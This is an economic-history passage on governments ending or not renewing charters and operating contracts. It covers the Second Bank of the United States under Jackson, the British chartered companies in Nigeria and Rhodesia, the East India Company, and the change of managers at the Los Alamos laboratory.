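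President James Madison had opposed the first Bank in 1791 and supported a new one only in April 1814, to finance the war. He withdrew his support when peace talks went well that year. Peace came in 1815, but federal finances kept deteriorating and many state banks still refused to redeem their notes, so Madison changed his mind again and signed the second Bank's charter in April 1816. His signing it in peacetime suggests that the government missed the Bank's currency at least as much as its loans.

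### Biddle applies early

The second Bank nearly went bankrupt within two years. Its next president, Langdon Cheves, saved it by calling in loans and demanding coin from state banks, which pushed many of them into bankruptcy and deepened the depression that began in 1819. Nicholas Biddle, who took over in 1823, ran the Bank well. Yet some states whose legislators had supported the charter turned against the Bank after honest and capable managers were in charge. Green tentatively suggests that debtors wanted easier credit than a well-run national bank would allow. If he is right, better service could not have secured renewal.

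Jackson became president in 1829 and questioned the Bank's value that December, more than six years before its charter was due to expire on 3 March 1836. For a time the threat of non-renewal worked. In early 1832 the secretary of state, Edward Livingston, sent Biddle what appear to have been Jackson's terms, which Rousseau (2017) sets out in *The Life and Legacy of the Second Bank of the United States*. The government would give up its stake in the Bank, and the president would appoint a director at every branch. States could tax the Bank's property, and the only land the Bank could keep would be land it had taken for unpaid debts. Biddle wrote that, as far as he knew, the Bank would immediately accept every change Jackson wanted.

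By then, however, the Bank's supporters had asked Congress for a new charter. They did so in January 1832, four years early and with a presidential election coming that autumn. They argued publicly, and reasonably, that a bank with loans all over the country would need years to wind up its business if Congress refused. But Henry Clay, who was running against Jackson, also stood to gain from the timing, because a veto might lose Jackson votes and a signature would give Clay a political victory. Jackson's advisers persuaded Congress to investigate the Bank, which delayed the bill until May. The final version contained none of the concessions Biddle had been willing to make. It would have extended the charter by fifteen years (*King Andrew and the Bank*, *Humanities*, 2008), and it passed by 107 votes to 86 in the House and 28 to 20 in the Senate.

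Jackson vetoed the recharter bill on 10 July. In the *Bank Veto Message, July 10, 1832*, he conceded that a national bank was in many ways convenient for the government, but he objected to this Bank's privileges and complained that the bill would give its shareholders at least another seven million dollars. The Bank's supporters had only 55 percent of the votes in the House and 58 percent in the Senate, short of the two-thirds needed to override him. Biddle was delighted with the message. He told Clay that it had the fury of "a chained panther biting the bars of his cage" and expected it to help remove Jackson from office, but Jackson won re-election in a landslide.

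Rousseau suspects that the deal collapsed, though both men seemed ready for it, because Clay turned the Bank into an election issue. Morrison (2015), in *This Means (Bank) War!*, argues that Jackson came to believe no reform could stop the Bank from growing more powerful, so he attacked while he still could, as a state might start a preventive war. On that view, even a bill with all the concessions would have failed, because Jackson did not expect the Bank to keep to them. The two explanations are hard to separate, since a bill that dropped the agreed terms would have confirmed the suspicions Morrison describes. Either way, a firm that offers concessions to save its charter also has to convince the government that it will keep to them after the renewal, when the government can no longer threaten to let the charter lapse.

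### Moving the money first

After the election the Bank still had more than three years of its charter left. Under section 16 of that charter, the government's money had to go into the Bank unless the Treasury secretary ordered otherwise, in which case he had to give Congress his reasons. The House investigated and concluded that the deposits were safe. Jackson wanted them removed anyway, and went through two Treasury secretaries before he found one who would give the order. He dismissed the second, William Duane, for refusing. Resolutions before the Senate, on which Southard spoke in January 1834, accused Jackson of assuming a power over the Treasury that the law did not give him.

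Roger Taney signed the order in late September 1833 and defended it that December in the Treasury Department's *Report from the Secretary of the Treasury*. He accused the Bank of hiding its lending decisions from the government-appointed directors and of spending its money on propaganda for a new charter. He also gave a reason that would have applied even if the Bank had behaved perfectly. The Bank had $18.4 million in notes in circulation, and people far from the big cities valued them because the government accepted them for taxes. The government would stop accepting them when the charter ended. If no other currency was ready, he wrote, the resulting distress might "compel Congress, against its wishes, to recharter the bank". Jackson had told his cabinet much the same on 18 September, arguing that the government needed a working substitute before the charter ended and that it was "safer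 to begin it too soon than to delay it too long" (Project Gutenberg text).

Taney thought the Bank was deliberately making itself harder to drop. Its loans grew from $42.4 million at the end of 1830 to $70.4 million in May 1832, a rise of two-thirds in sixteen months. They fell to $61.6 million by about the time of Jackson's re-election but rose to $64.2 million by August 1833, although the Bank now had good reason to start winding down. Taney, a Treasury secretary hostile to the Bank, isn't the best judge of its motives. It may have lent more simply because business was good or because it still hoped for renewal. British railway operators who invested more as their contracts ran out may have had equally mixed motives. Whatever the Bank intended, more loans and notes outstanding in March 1836 would have made the changeover more painful.

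Before the government could stop using the Bank, it needed other banks willing to replace it. In the summer of 1833 Jackson sent Amos Kendall, one of his informal advisers, to sound out state banks in Baltimore, Philadelphia, New York and Boston. Kendall had orders not to reveal that the government was likely to remove its deposits from the Bank. Many New York bankers were afraid that the Bank would punish them, and they also disliked having to move public money around the country for free.

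The Bank of America, whose directors were all Whigs, members of the party that opposed Jackson, was the first New York bank to welcome Kendall. Its president thought he could profit from the transfers. Kendall then told the Mechanics' Bank, which Jackson's friends controlled and which had turned him down, that the Bank of America had accepted. The Mechanics' Bank accepted within a day, and the Manhattan Company soon followed. Rousseau's chart of the new arrangement shows seven state banks: those three, and one each in Philadelphia, Baltimore, Boston and Washington. In return for the deposits, the state banks agreed to do everything the Bank of the United States had done for the Treasury and to honour each other's notes. They had to provide security whenever the deposits exceeded half their paid-in capital.

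The "removal" of the deposits was gradual. *Thirty Years' View*, the memoir of Jackson's Senate ally Thomas Hart Benton, explains that the order only told tax collectors to stop paying money into the Bank. The government then spent the existing balance as it needed to. When the order took effect at the start of October, the Bank held $9.9 million of public money, equal to about a sixth of its loans. In the terms used earlier, this was a phased transfer while the charter was still in force.

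Jackson's opponents did not think the charter allowed the removal of the government's deposits. A report to Congress in the FRASER archive argued that holding public money was one of the benefits the Bank had paid for, so the government could not take it away without good cause. If so, the removal was a kind of early termination. Taney answered that the shareholders had accepted a contract that gave the Treasury secretary this power. His reading fits the wording better, since the section's only condition on the power is the duty to report to Congress.

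### Biddle's contraction

Biddle could retaliate by having the Bank lend less and call in old loans, which could make money scarce for merchants all over the country. According to the Bank's monthly statements, as Taney reported them, the Bank had started doing this before he gave the order, while Kendall was making his inquiries.

| Millions of dollars, 1833 | August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
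| Loans and bills of exchange | 64.2 | 62.7 | 60.1 |
| Government deposits in the Bank | 7.6 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| Gold and silver in its vaults | 10.0 | 10.2 | 10.7 |

Taney made the contraction look larger by adding the $2.3 million rise in government deposits to the $4.1 million cut in loans. He then added two to three million for lending that state banks had cut in self-defence, for a total of nearly $9 million in two months. The deposits came from taxes, which merchants would have had to pay whichever bank held the money. The $4.1 million, about 6 percent of the Bank's loans, is a better measure of what Biddle had chosen to do up to then. State banks were affected, though, because the amount they owed the Bank rose from about $0.4 million to $2.3 million over the same two months, and the Bank could demand it in coin at any time.

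The contraction continued into 1834, and some of it was probably unavoidable. Biddle told the journalist Charles Hammond in March that he had to cut loans because the Bank was losing its deposits and because hostile officials could collect its notes and present them for coin at any branch. But a few weeks earlier he had written to the federal judge Joseph Hopkinson that relief would have to come from Congress, and that the Bank felt no duty to repair the damage done by "these miserable people". According to Hill, Biddle hoped to cause a backlash that would force Jackson to return the deposits and perhaps even renew the charter. A partisan tract of the time, also in FRASER, describes share prices down by 10 to 40 percent and borrowers unable to get a mortgage even at the highest legal interest rate.

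The Bank's contraction failed as a counter-threat. In April 1834 the House voted against a new charter and in favour of leaving the deposits in the state banks, less than two years after it had voted to renew. The change was partly due to the intervening elections, but the contraction also seems to have hurt the Bank's cause. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *The Monster of Chestnut Street*, it showed even the Bank's supporters that the Bank could abuse its power. The Whigs then lost the 1834 congressional elections.

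Biddle had little financial leverage over the Treasury. The General Farm could frighten Louis XVI because it had lent him so much money. The American government, by contrast, had millions on deposit with the Bank, collected unusually high customs revenue, and finished paying off the national debt in 1835. Biddle could make merchants and other borrowers suffer, but he could not stop the government from paying its bills, and many of those who suffered blamed him.

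### Did the early move make the refusal stick?

The charter expired on 3 March 1836, and Biddle's Bank carried on under a charter from Pennsylvania. The currency crisis Taney had feared at expiry did not happen. He had given the country two and a half years to get used to other notes, whereas in 1811 Congress had refused to renew the first Bank's charter only weeks before it ran out.

Even so, moving the deposits early probably did not decide the matter. Jackson's second term ran until March 1837, a year after the charter expired, and he would have vetoed any new one. In 1832 the Bank's supporters had fallen well short of the two-thirds needed to override his veto. Taney's argument concerned the less likely case that a currency collapse in 1836 would be bad enough to win them the missing votes. Moving the deposits early reduced that risk. It also gave the state banks that received the money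 a reason to defend the new arrangement, and some of Jackson's supporters had been counting on this. The Spectator in London reported in October 1833 that Jackson owed his re-election "very considerably" to people who expected to benefit from the transfer. Rousseau (2021) concludes from private letters and official documents that banks in New York City helped destroy the Bank.

The United States came close to reversing its refusal to renew the Second Bank almost as quickly as it had reversed its refusal to renew the First. In August 1841 the Whigs, led by Clay, passed a bill through both houses for a third national bank. It would have had $30 million in capital, a third of it government-owned, a 7 percent limit on dividends and a clause allowing Congress to end the charter after five years. John Tyler, a former Democrat who had become president only because William Henry Harrison died a month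 after taking office, vetoed the bill on 9 September.

Removing the deposits early also had drawbacks. It gave Biddle both a reason and an excuse to contract, so Jackson was partly responsible for the distress of 1833–34. It also ended the Bank's supervision of the state banks, since Biddle no longer felt any responsibility for the currency. And it came too late to be a bargaining tool. The outside-option principle describes how a good alternative changes the deal a party can get by staying, but by 1833 Jackson intended to leave, and Biddle could no longer win renewal by agreeing to the terms of early 1832.

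### The panic of 1837

On 10 May 1837, after depositors rushed to withdraw coin, the New York banks stopped redeeming their notes. Banks elsewhere followed, and Rousseau describes a recession that lasted six years. If the Bank war caused all this, the refusal to renew the Bank's charter did great economic damage.

The traditional account blames Jackson. Without the Bank to restrain them, the state banks that held public money lent it freely and fed a boom in public land sales. In June 1836 Congress arranged to distribute the government's surplus among the states, starting the following year. A few weeks later Jackson issued the Specie Circular, which ordered buyers of public land to pay in gold or silver. The order drew coin from eastern banks to the west, and the distribution drained the eastern banks further.

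Peter Temin challenged the first half of this story in *The Jacksonian Economy* (1969). He calculated that growth in the country's stock of gold and silver, mainly from Mexican silver, was more than enough to explain the whole expansion of money. American merchants had previously sent much of this silver to China to pay for goods, but British opium sales changed that trade and more of it stayed in the United States. By his account, the boom would have come even if Jackson had renewed the charter.

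Knodell (2006), in *Rethinking the Jacksonian Economy*, used state bank balance sheets from 1830 to 1836 and found that removing the second Bank magnified the boom in bank lending. This does not necessarily contradict Temin, since the silver inflow may have started the boom and the loss of the Bank may have made it bigger.

The crash may have had different causes from the boom. In *Jacksonian Monetary Policy, Specie Flows, and the Panic of 1837* (2002), Rousseau used government documents and newspapers to trace how the largest New York banks lost their coin. He mainly blamed transfers of government money between banks and the western demand for coin that Jackson's policy had created, rather than the official distribution of the surplus or a shock from abroad. Jackson could have issued the Specie Circular, which drove the western demand, with the Bank still in place. The transfers are easier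 to connect to the refusal to renew the Bank's charter. The Bank had moved government money between its own branches, but when the Treasury moved it between separate banks, the bank that lost the deposit could also lose coin. The state banks had promised to do this job as well as the Bank had, but they could not do so in 1837.

Rousseau argues in a later paper that the end of the Bank probably also had a long-run benefit, because banking then spread more widely and capital went to better uses. The United States did not create another central bank until 1913.

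## Chartered companies that governed territory

When the second Bank of the United States lost its charter, the Treasury could split the Bank's work among existing state banks. Britain had a harder problem in the 1890s with two companies it had chartered in Africa. The Royal Niger Company ruled a large part of what is now Nigeria, and the British South Africa Company ruled what are now Zimbabwe and Zambia. They employed the police, ran the courts and collected the taxes, so Britain couldn't drop either company until someone else could do all this and pay for it.

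### How a company came to govern

A royal charter turned a group of investors into a legal body and allowed it, under British law, to govern. The company had to acquire the territory itself from African rulers, by treaty or conquest.

The Niger company already had 37 treaties when it received its charter in July 1886. Sir Michael Hicks Beach, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, described the arrangement to Parliament, as recorded in Hansard's *Royal Niger Company Consolidated Fund*. The charter recognised the treaties, in which chiefs had ceded territory to the company, and let it charge customs duties to cover the cost of administration. The government could inspect the administrative accounts but otherwise had little control. By 1899 the company had about 300 treaties and claimed half a million square miles, with perhaps 30 million people. Hansard's *Royal Niger Company Bill* includes treaty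 forms read out by the Irish member of parliament John Dillon. In one, the chiefs gave up their whole territory for ever, and in return the company promised to leave their laws alone and not to take private property without agreeing on a price.

The British South Africa Company, led by the mining magnate Cecil Rhodes, received its charter in October 1889. The Colonial Secretary thought a charter would give the government more control than if Rhodes and his partners registered an ordinary company, which might follow its own policy and drag Britain into a war. The government also hoped to keep order among the white prospectors pouring into the region without administering it.

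The company gained its powers in stages, which the Privy Council's judicial committee, the highest court for Britain's colonies, traced in *In re Southern Rhodesia* (1919). In 1888 Lobengula, king of the Ndebele, whom the British called the Matabele, sold mining rights to one of Rhodes's associates. The Colonial Office warned the company that these rights did not include a right to govern. In 1890 the company sent an armed column to occupy Mashonaland, the country to the east. The next year the Crown claimed jurisdiction there, its High Commissioner appointed magistrates, and the company issued rules on police, arms and liquor. In 1893 the company went to war with Lobengula, who died while fleeing early in 1894.

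That left nobody else able to govern. The British government considered direct rule but rejected it because the company already had staff there and was willing to raise the money. Under an agreement of May 1894, the company chose the Administrator, the judge and the council, subject to London's approval. It paid the Administrator and the judge, made laws and set taxes.

### The Niger company and the French

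The Niger charter had no review date, and the company assumed its position was permanent. The government could remove the company only by revoking the charter, which this report calls early termination.

The company gave grounds for complaint long before the government acted. Its charter did not authorise any trade monopoly, and a treaty the European powers signed in Berlin in 1885 required free navigation on the Niger. The company got a monopoly anyway, through licences, customs certificates and rules about where boats could stop for fuel. Dillon calculated from its accounts that rival traders paid £2,333 in import and export duties in 1887 and only £232 in 1897, while the company's own payments rose from about £48,400 to £93,000. The rivals were already small in 1887, though, when they paid less than 5 percent of these duties. The rules also cut off the people of Brass, on the coast, who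 were used to trading freely with the interior. They rose against the company, and in 1895 the government sent Sir John Kirk to investigate.

The company kept its charter through all this, until rivalry with France led the government to end it. French troops were advancing into country that the company claimed, and in 1897 and 1898 Britain and France came close to war. Hicks Beach said that the company's officers naturally thought first of local trade, and that giving them a free hand against the French might have led to "a great and terrible war". The government therefore took over the defence of the frontier, and from 1897 the Colonial Office raised the West African Frontier Force under the army officer Frederick Lugard. Crown officers then dealt with the French while the company dealt with the Africans. Hicks Beach gave the waste and friction of this double administration as the main reason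 for ending the charter.

The government had raised the force to stop France, not to prepare a replacement for the company, but it now had its own troops in the territory. The constabulary had been the largest item in the company's administrative budget, at £41,137 out of roughly £115,000 in 1898. The government had therefore already done much of the hardest part of replacing the company by the time it took over the courts and customs.

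The government also waited until the danger from France had passed. Britain and France settled their borders in treaties of June 1898 and March 1899. According to *Europe and Africa*, Lord Salisbury, the prime minister and foreign secretary, told the Treasury on 15 June 1899 that the government wished to relieve the company of its political powers, and Sir George Goldie, who ran the company, agreed terms by 30 June. Two weeks seems too short to settle such a complicated bargain, and Henry Labouchere, a member of parliament, dated the start of negotiations to 1897. The Edinburgh Gazette (1900) announced that the Queen had revoked the charter on 28 December 1899. The Crown took over at the start of 1900, and Lugard became the first High Commissioner of Northern Nigeria.

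### What Britain paid

The government paid the company £865,000 in four parts. Members of parliament objected to all four, mostly in the debates recorded in Hansard's *Second Reading*.

| What the money was for | Amount | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Paying off a £250,000 debt charged on the territory's customs | £300,000 | The company itself held £117,000 of the debt |
| Past spending on administration beyond what customs brought in | £300,000 | The company's trade had been profitable all along |
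| Land, mineral rights and disruption to business | £150,000 | The government gave no valuation |
| Buildings, boats and stores | £115,000 | Some of the boats were old hulks |

The debt went back to the beginning of the charter. Hicks Beach explained in Hansard that the government had let the company charge £12,500 a year to the territory's customs to recover what it spent on acquiring political rights before 1886. The company turned this annual charge into stock paying 5 percent, which the government could redeem early only at a 20 percent premium. If the company held £117,000 of that stock, as the MP Sydney Buxton said, about £705,000 of the £865,000 went to the company and the rest to other investors.

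The company also kept its trading stations and wharves, and would receive half of any mineral royalties from part of Northern Nigeria for 99 years. The Crown got the treaties, some 500 square miles of land along the river, a steamer, barracks, a gaol and a courthouse.

The payment for past administration is the most doubtful. Over twelve years the company had spent an average of £24,000 a year more on governing than it collected. The company did spend this money, and the Foreign Office had received the accounts every year, so Dillon went too far in calling the deficit bogus. But in 1898 the company itself paid all of the export duties and all but £260 of the import duties. Higher duties would mostly have moved money from its trading account to its administrative account. The size of the deficit therefore depended partly on how heavily the company chose to tax itself, and in 1898 its trade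 made a profit of £94,000.

Hicks Beach offered a reasonable defence, arguing that the company would have spent only what it needed to protect its trade if it had known that the government would end the charter. It had invested in the territory because it expected to stay. French water companies seem to have invested less because they did not expect to stay. As with the water companies' pipes, though, the value of the chartered company's improvements was hard to check because the company kept the books.

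Investors thought the company had done well. Its £10 shares stood at £10 11s. in July 1897, £15 10s. a year later and £19 to £21 in the summer of 1899. Trading profits rose by more than a third between 1897 and 1898, which explains some of the increase but probably not all of it. Joseph Chamberlain, the Colonial Secretary, stayed out of the later votes on the bill because he owned shares. The king of France had similarly been a silent investor in the General Farm. Dillon proposed cutting the payment to £400,000. Salisbury told the House of Lords, according to Hansard, that it was only fair for the company to receive "a handsome and sufficient price".

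Paying a firm when its charter ends makes it less likely to obstruct the changeover, but also gives it less reason to fear losing the charter. The prepared state in the earlier worked example gained 115 by refusing, so it could pay the outgoing firm up to that much without ending up worse off. A firm that had hoped for concessions worth 300 and gets 115 instead still has something to fear. The Niger shareholders apparently had nothing to fear, and a firm in that position has no reason to behave better to keep its charter.

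The government had bought only the loss-making part of the business. In 1904 a member of parliament asked what income the Treasury had received from buying a company that paid dividends. Austen Chamberlain, by then the Chancellor, replied that the payment had covered the company's powers of government and that Britain had bought no shares (Hansard, 1904).

### A review date and no successor

Article 33 of the British South Africa Company's charter, as printed in The Gazette, allowed the Crown to change or repeal the parts of the charter on administration after 25 years, and every ten years after that. Ministers could point to this article when critics complained that they were handing a large part of southern Africa to a business for ever. As with the Bank of England, the charter continued unless the government acted.

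In 1896, well before the British South Africa Company's charter was due for renewal, the Ndebele and the Shona rose against the company's rule, and it looked as though London might revoke the charter. *The political economy of Southern Rhodesia* argues that this was why Rhodes proposed giving white settlers seats on a new Legislative Council, which they had been demanding without success. The Colonial Office agreed, presumably because the settlers would act as a check on the company. The council met under an order of 1898, and settlers won more seats in 1902, 1907 and 1912. The threat to end the charter thus won a concession from the company. It also led to the creation of the body that would replace the company, although nobody seems to have planned this. The Africans whose revolt had caused the alarm gained almost nothing.

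In 1907 visiting directors promised the settlers a majority on the council, with the company keeping control of finance. The letters in HMSO's *Correspondence Relating to the Constitution of Southern Rhodesia* (1914) show that the company wanted more protection when it came to put this into law. In January 1911 the directors warned that a council with no responsibility for running the country could refuse to vote money and paralyse the administration. They asked that the Administrator be able to spend public revenue without the council's approval if that happened. Lewis Harcourt, the Colonial Secretary, replied that this was not what the directors had promised. He would not put the clause to the king before the elected members had given their opinion of it.

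The order, finally issued in 1911, let the council consider spending or taxes only if the Administrator proposed them first. The settlers could block the company's laws but could not run a department or draw up a budget. They were not yet much of an alternative government and had little wish to become one. In the 1914 election no opponent of the charter won a seat, and its supporters won a clear majority of the votes cast. In Hansard (1914), Sir Godfrey Baring, a member of parliament, put the vote at 2,917 to 2,131, and Harcourt put it at 3,324 to 1,733, out of 9,502 people on the roll. The settlers probably saw that if the company left, they would have to pay for the administration themselves or join South Africa.

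Harcourt also faced a legal dispute over who owned the land that the company had not yet granted to anyone. The company and the council had been arguing about this since 1902, and in July 1914 the government referred the question to the Privy Council. That month Harcourt told the Commons that he did not expect to be able to make a statement on the charter (Hansard, 1914). By the review date, 29 October, Britain had been at war for nearly three months, and the government let the company carry on for another ten years.

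In 1914 the government could not credibly have threatened not to continue the charter, as it had no one to put in the company's place. But it used the occasion to make it easier to end company rule later. Under the *Draft Supplemental Charter* of 1915, the Crown could end company rule at any time, without waiting for the ten years to run out, if a majority of all the council's members asked for responsible government, meaning a cabinet that answered to a locally elected legislature. The government could therefore act as soon as a successor appeared. The company would also get no compensation for public buildings that it put up out of tax revenue after October 1914, which stopped part of the price of ending company rule from growing.

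### Who owned the land

In July 1918 the Privy Council ruled on who owned the unallocated land, after hearing arguments for four parties. The company claimed the land through a concession from Lobengula and through long occupation. The settlers' representatives said that it belonged to the public and should pass to whatever government came next. The Crown also claimed it. Lawyers paid by sympathisers in Britain argued for the Africans, who had lived on the land long before the company or the Crown took an interest in it.

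Lord Sumner, who gave the committee's reasons, held that the land had belonged to the Crown since the conquest of Lobengula, because a British company that conquers territory does so on the Crown's behalf. The concession had only let its holder allot land in Lobengula's name, without transferring any. Sumner rejected the African claim in a few pages, placing the peoples of Southern Rhodesia near the bottom of a scale of social organisation and doubting that their rights counted as private property. Even if those rights had counted, he said, the Crown had extinguished them by setting up white settlement and native reserves. "Whoever now owns the unalienated lands, the natives do not," he concluded. The Africans' lawyers had little evidence, partly because the war had prevented them from gathering more, and the committee declined to order a further inquiry.

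The company lost the land but won the right to recover its losses from governing. It had covered the administration's deficit from its own money every year. Sumner reasoned that someone who spends his own money carrying out another's instructions can normally expect to be repaid unless the two have agreed otherwise, and the Crown and the company had not. While the company governed, it could reimburse itself from land sales. If the Crown ended the company's rule, the Crown would have to ensure that the company recovered whatever was still owed, from land sales or public funds.

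The government could have settled this much earlier. In 1898 the company proposed making its deficits a public debt of the territory, but the Colonial Office refused to commit itself. Sumner remarked that a single sentence in 1894, when nobody knew whether the country was worth anything, would have resolved the whole matter. Instead the government reached its review date in 1914 without knowing who owned most of the territory or what it would owe if it dropped the company.

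In 1899 Dillon predicted that the Niger payment would set a precedent and that the South African company would one day ask for £10 million. The company did later claim a large sum, though the Privy Council relied on a general principle about agents, not on the Niger case. In July 1919 the government appointed a commission under Lord Cave to examine the claim (Hansard 1919). Cave found that £4,435,000, about five times the Niger payment, would have been due if company rule had ended in March 1918, but he did not say who should pay it.

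The ruling also gave the company less reason to keep governing. It had always lost money on governing, and it now knew that it would not own the land when its rule ended. The Crown recognised its mineral rights as separate private property, which it would keep whoever governed. By 1919 the company had little to lose from leaving, provided that somebody reimbursed its losses from governing.

### The settlers take over

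The settlers also changed their minds about company rule. In the 1920 election, every candidate who wanted it to continue lost, according to Hansard (1920). Eleven of the thirteen elected members belonged to the Responsible Government Party, and the council voted by 12 to 5 to ask for self-government, with one of the company's appointed members in the majority. The vote met the first condition in the supplemental charter. The second was evidence that the territory was fit for self-government, financially and otherwise.

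Colonial Office officials had doubts about granting responsible government, and not only because of money. In 1919 Sir Henry Lambert wrote that there was no precedent for giving it to 30,000 whites who would rule a million blacks, and he pointed to the difficulties that self-government had caused in Natal, in South Africa. *Southern Rhodesia and responsible government* quotes him, and also quotes Winston Churchill, who became Colonial Secretary in 1921 and later told a Rhodesian politician, "I still don't know why I did it." One likely reason is that the alternatives were expensive or unpopular. Under direct rule, the Crown would have taken on the administration's costs, and the elections had shown little settler support for direct rule.

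Lord Milner, Churchill's predecessor, had thought the change premature. Churchill appointed a committee under Lord Buxton, a recent Governor-General of South Africa. In 1921 it recommended that the voters choose once they had an actual constitution to consider. A delegation of settlers negotiated one in London, and the council approved the draft in January 1922. In April, as *Europe and Africa* recounts, the South African government offered terms for union, so the voters could compare two complete alternatives, neither of which was company rule.

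On 27 October 1922, 8,774 voters, or 59 percent, chose self-government and 5,989 chose union with South Africa. The British and South African governments and the company had all favoured union. Many settlers were of British origin and feared domination by South Africa's Afrikaners, and some thought that South Africa was unstable after the armed strike on the Rand earlier that year.

Property qualifications kept nearly all Africans from voting. Fewer than 15,000 people voted in a territory of about a million, so about 1.5 percent of the population chose the government. The settlers were a ready successor only in the sense that they could staff a cabinet and raise taxes, many of which fell on people who had no vote. London accepted this as good enough, though the new constitution kept a British veto over laws that singled out Africans.

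Britain annexed Southern Rhodesia in September 1923, and the settlers' government took office on 1 October, about a year before the ten-year continuation would have run out. The company accepted the early termination and kept its mineral rights. Britain paid it £3.75 million, less than Cave's figure, and recovered £2 million of this from the new colony.

Northern Rhodesia, now Zambia, had far fewer settlers. In February 1922 its voters rejected a merger with the south by 1,417 to 310. They generally wanted the Crown to take over, which it did in 1924. The Colonial Office was therefore able to govern a territory itself when settlers could not take over, which suggests that it could have done the same in the south if it had been willing to pay.

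### The East India Company

The founders of the British South Africa Company modelled it on the East India Company, according to South African History Online's *Queen Victoria issues charter formation British South Africa Company*. The East India Company had both traded and governed, and Parliament ended its trading role well before its governing role. Its charter came up for renewal every twenty years. In 1813 Parliament ended the company's monopoly of trade with India, and in 1833 it ended the monopoly of trade with China and told the company to stop trading. Private merchants in London, Liverpool and elsewhere were eager to take over the trade, but no one had a substitute for the company's army, courts and tax collectors, so Parliament left it governing India both times. In 1833 Parliament also guaranteed the shareholders a dividend of 10.5 percent a year, paid by Indian taxpayers. The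 next renewal, in 1853, set no end date. Parliament transferred the government of India to the Crown only in 1858, after the rebellion of 1857. The Crown took over the company's army and most of its officials, and the shareholders received their dividend until 1874.

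## Contractors that run nuclear weapons laboratories, 2003–2021

Officials call some American and British nuclear weapons laboratories government-owned and contractor-operated. The government owns the site, the equipment and the weapon designs, and a university or a group of companies manages the laboratory for a fixed term. The contracts are written so that most of the staff stay if the government changes the managers. When the Crown took over the government of India in 1858, it also kept most of the East India Company's officials, because it had nobody else to do the work.

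Government ownership of a nuclear weapons laboratory is meant to let the state depend completely on the laboratory without depending much on the firm that runs it. The US government changed the operator of Los Alamos in 2006 and again in 2018, each time after a contract had run out. The British government ended the contract for its Atomic Weapons Establishment about four years early and took over the operating company in 2021.

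### How a laboratory changes hands

The American government repays the operator's costs and adds a fee. At Los Alamos, the maximum fee for work on the government's own programmes was about 4 percent of those costs in 2007 and 3 percent in 2014. The government also pays for the buildings and machines, so the operator has no investment of its own to withhold near the end of the contract, which French water companies seem to have done.

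The government starts a handover by inviting bids. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, described the latest Los Alamos competition in *Review of the National Nuclear Security Administration Report on the Los Alamos Contract Competition* (2019). Officials judged bidders on past performance, key managers and organisation, use of small businesses, and cost. A bidder needs a management team and a plan, but not a laboratory or thousands of physicists, because those are already there.

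The old operator then keeps running the laboratory while the winner prepares. Los Alamos National Security had from December 2005 to the end of May 2006 to prepare to take over Los Alamos. The Department of Energy's copy of its contract lists the cost of this period as $12.6 million, with no fee. The company inspected the site for problems it might inherit and reported 58, in areas such as fire protection, cyber security and the prevention of accidental chain reactions, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Contract Transition Activities at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2007). One clean-up project would cost about $1.7 billion and last until 2015.

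On the handover date, staff change employers but usually keep the same jobs. At Los Alamos, those who transferred kept their years of service towards severance pay. The contract also barred severance pay for anyone whom the next operator offered a job, so the government would not have to pay it to people who were still doing the same work.

Pensions took more arranging because the staff had belonged to the University of California's own plan. The new operator had to set up a plan for them that preserved the benefits they had earned, and a second, less tailored plan for new recruits. When its contract ended, it had to transfer its plans to the next operator. If the government found no next operator, the outgoing operator had to keep running the plans at public expense.

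The changeover itself cost $12.6 million, about 0.7 percent of what the government expected to spend on its own programmes at the laboratory in the following year. The inspector general reported that the new terms would raise expenses by about $176 million because of higher pay and retirement contributions, larger fees, and New Mexico taxes. The laboratory had to cover this increase, and the cost of correcting the inherited problems, within a budget of about $2 billion a year.

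### The University of California has to compete

The University had managed Los Alamos since 1943, when scientists there began designing the first atomic bombs. It also ran Livermore, the other laboratory that designs warheads. It did so under a no-bid contract that the government renewed regularly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UC Gets Rival for Federal Contract*. A congressman complained at a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives (2003) that the University had never faced the possibility of competing. Nobody had much reason to take the contract's end dates seriously.

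That changed after a series of scandals, which Physics Today's *LANL Contract to Open for Bid* (2003) traces to a security case in 1999. In 2002 the laboratory fired two of its own investigators after they publicly alleged widespread fraud. On 30 April 2003 the energy secretary, Spencer Abraham, announced that he would open the contract to competition when it expired in September 2005.

Abraham decided against ending the University's contract early because doing so would disrupt the laboratory's work and damage morale. In his memorandum, printed in the Department of Energy's *DOE To Compete Los Alamos National Laboratory Management and Operations Contract* (2003), he praised the University's science but blamed it for "systemic management failures". He required any competition to keep the existing workforce and protect its pensions. He also wanted the University to bid, and denied that opening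 a contract to competition amounted to "a repudiation" of the firm that held it. In the University of California's *LabUPDATE* (2003), the University's president thanked him for a "strong statement of support".

This threat not to renew was mild, but Abraham made it 29 months ahead, which gave rivals time to organise. In February 2004 the University of Texas authorised its chancellor to spend up to $500,000 exploring a bid, and it later bid with the defence company Lockheed Martin. Andrew Jackson had needed an agent to go from city to city persuading nervous state banks to replace the Bank of the United States, but Abraham only had to promise a fair contest, because the winner would get a working laboratory.

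The prospect of losing the contract didn't quickly fix the laboratory's management. In July 2004, fifteen months after the announcement, the laboratory's director suspended operations over safety and security concerns, as GAO reported the next year. The problems had persisted, though the suspension might be a sign that the threat was working, since a manager with nothing to fear might have let them continue.

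In December 2005 the department chose Los Alamos National Security, a company owned by the University, the engineering firm Bechtel, BWX Technologies and Washington Group International. The Los Angeles Times' *UC Retains Contract for Los Alamos* called it a face-saving victory for the University.

The new contract also carried a much larger fee, which the University shared despite having been blamed for serious mismanagement. The University's fixed fee for its last eight months as sole operator was $5.8 million, according to the *FY2006 Appraisal of The University of California and Los Alamos National Laboratory* by the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that looks after nuclear weapons. The new company earned $58.2 million on the department's own work in its first full year. An equal split among the four partners would have given the University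 about $14.5 million, more than it used to get for a whole year of running the laboratory alone, but the actual split may have been different.

### Earning each extra year

The larger fee gave the operator something to lose, since in most years 70 percent of it depended on performance. The contract ran for only about seven years, but the operator could earn up to thirteen more, one at a time, by performing well. Unlike the Bank of England's charter, which had continued unless Parliament acted, the Los Alamos contract would end unless the operator kept earning more time. The government could therefore carry out its threat one year at a time, much as Schelling had suggested.

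In 2005, before the contract began, GAO recommended that the department first evaluate a trial of this design at another weapons laboratory, Sandia, but the department went ahead without doing so. GAO also noted that the Los Alamos operator could earn extra years with a lower performance score, and wanted the department to reserve them for operators rated outstanding.

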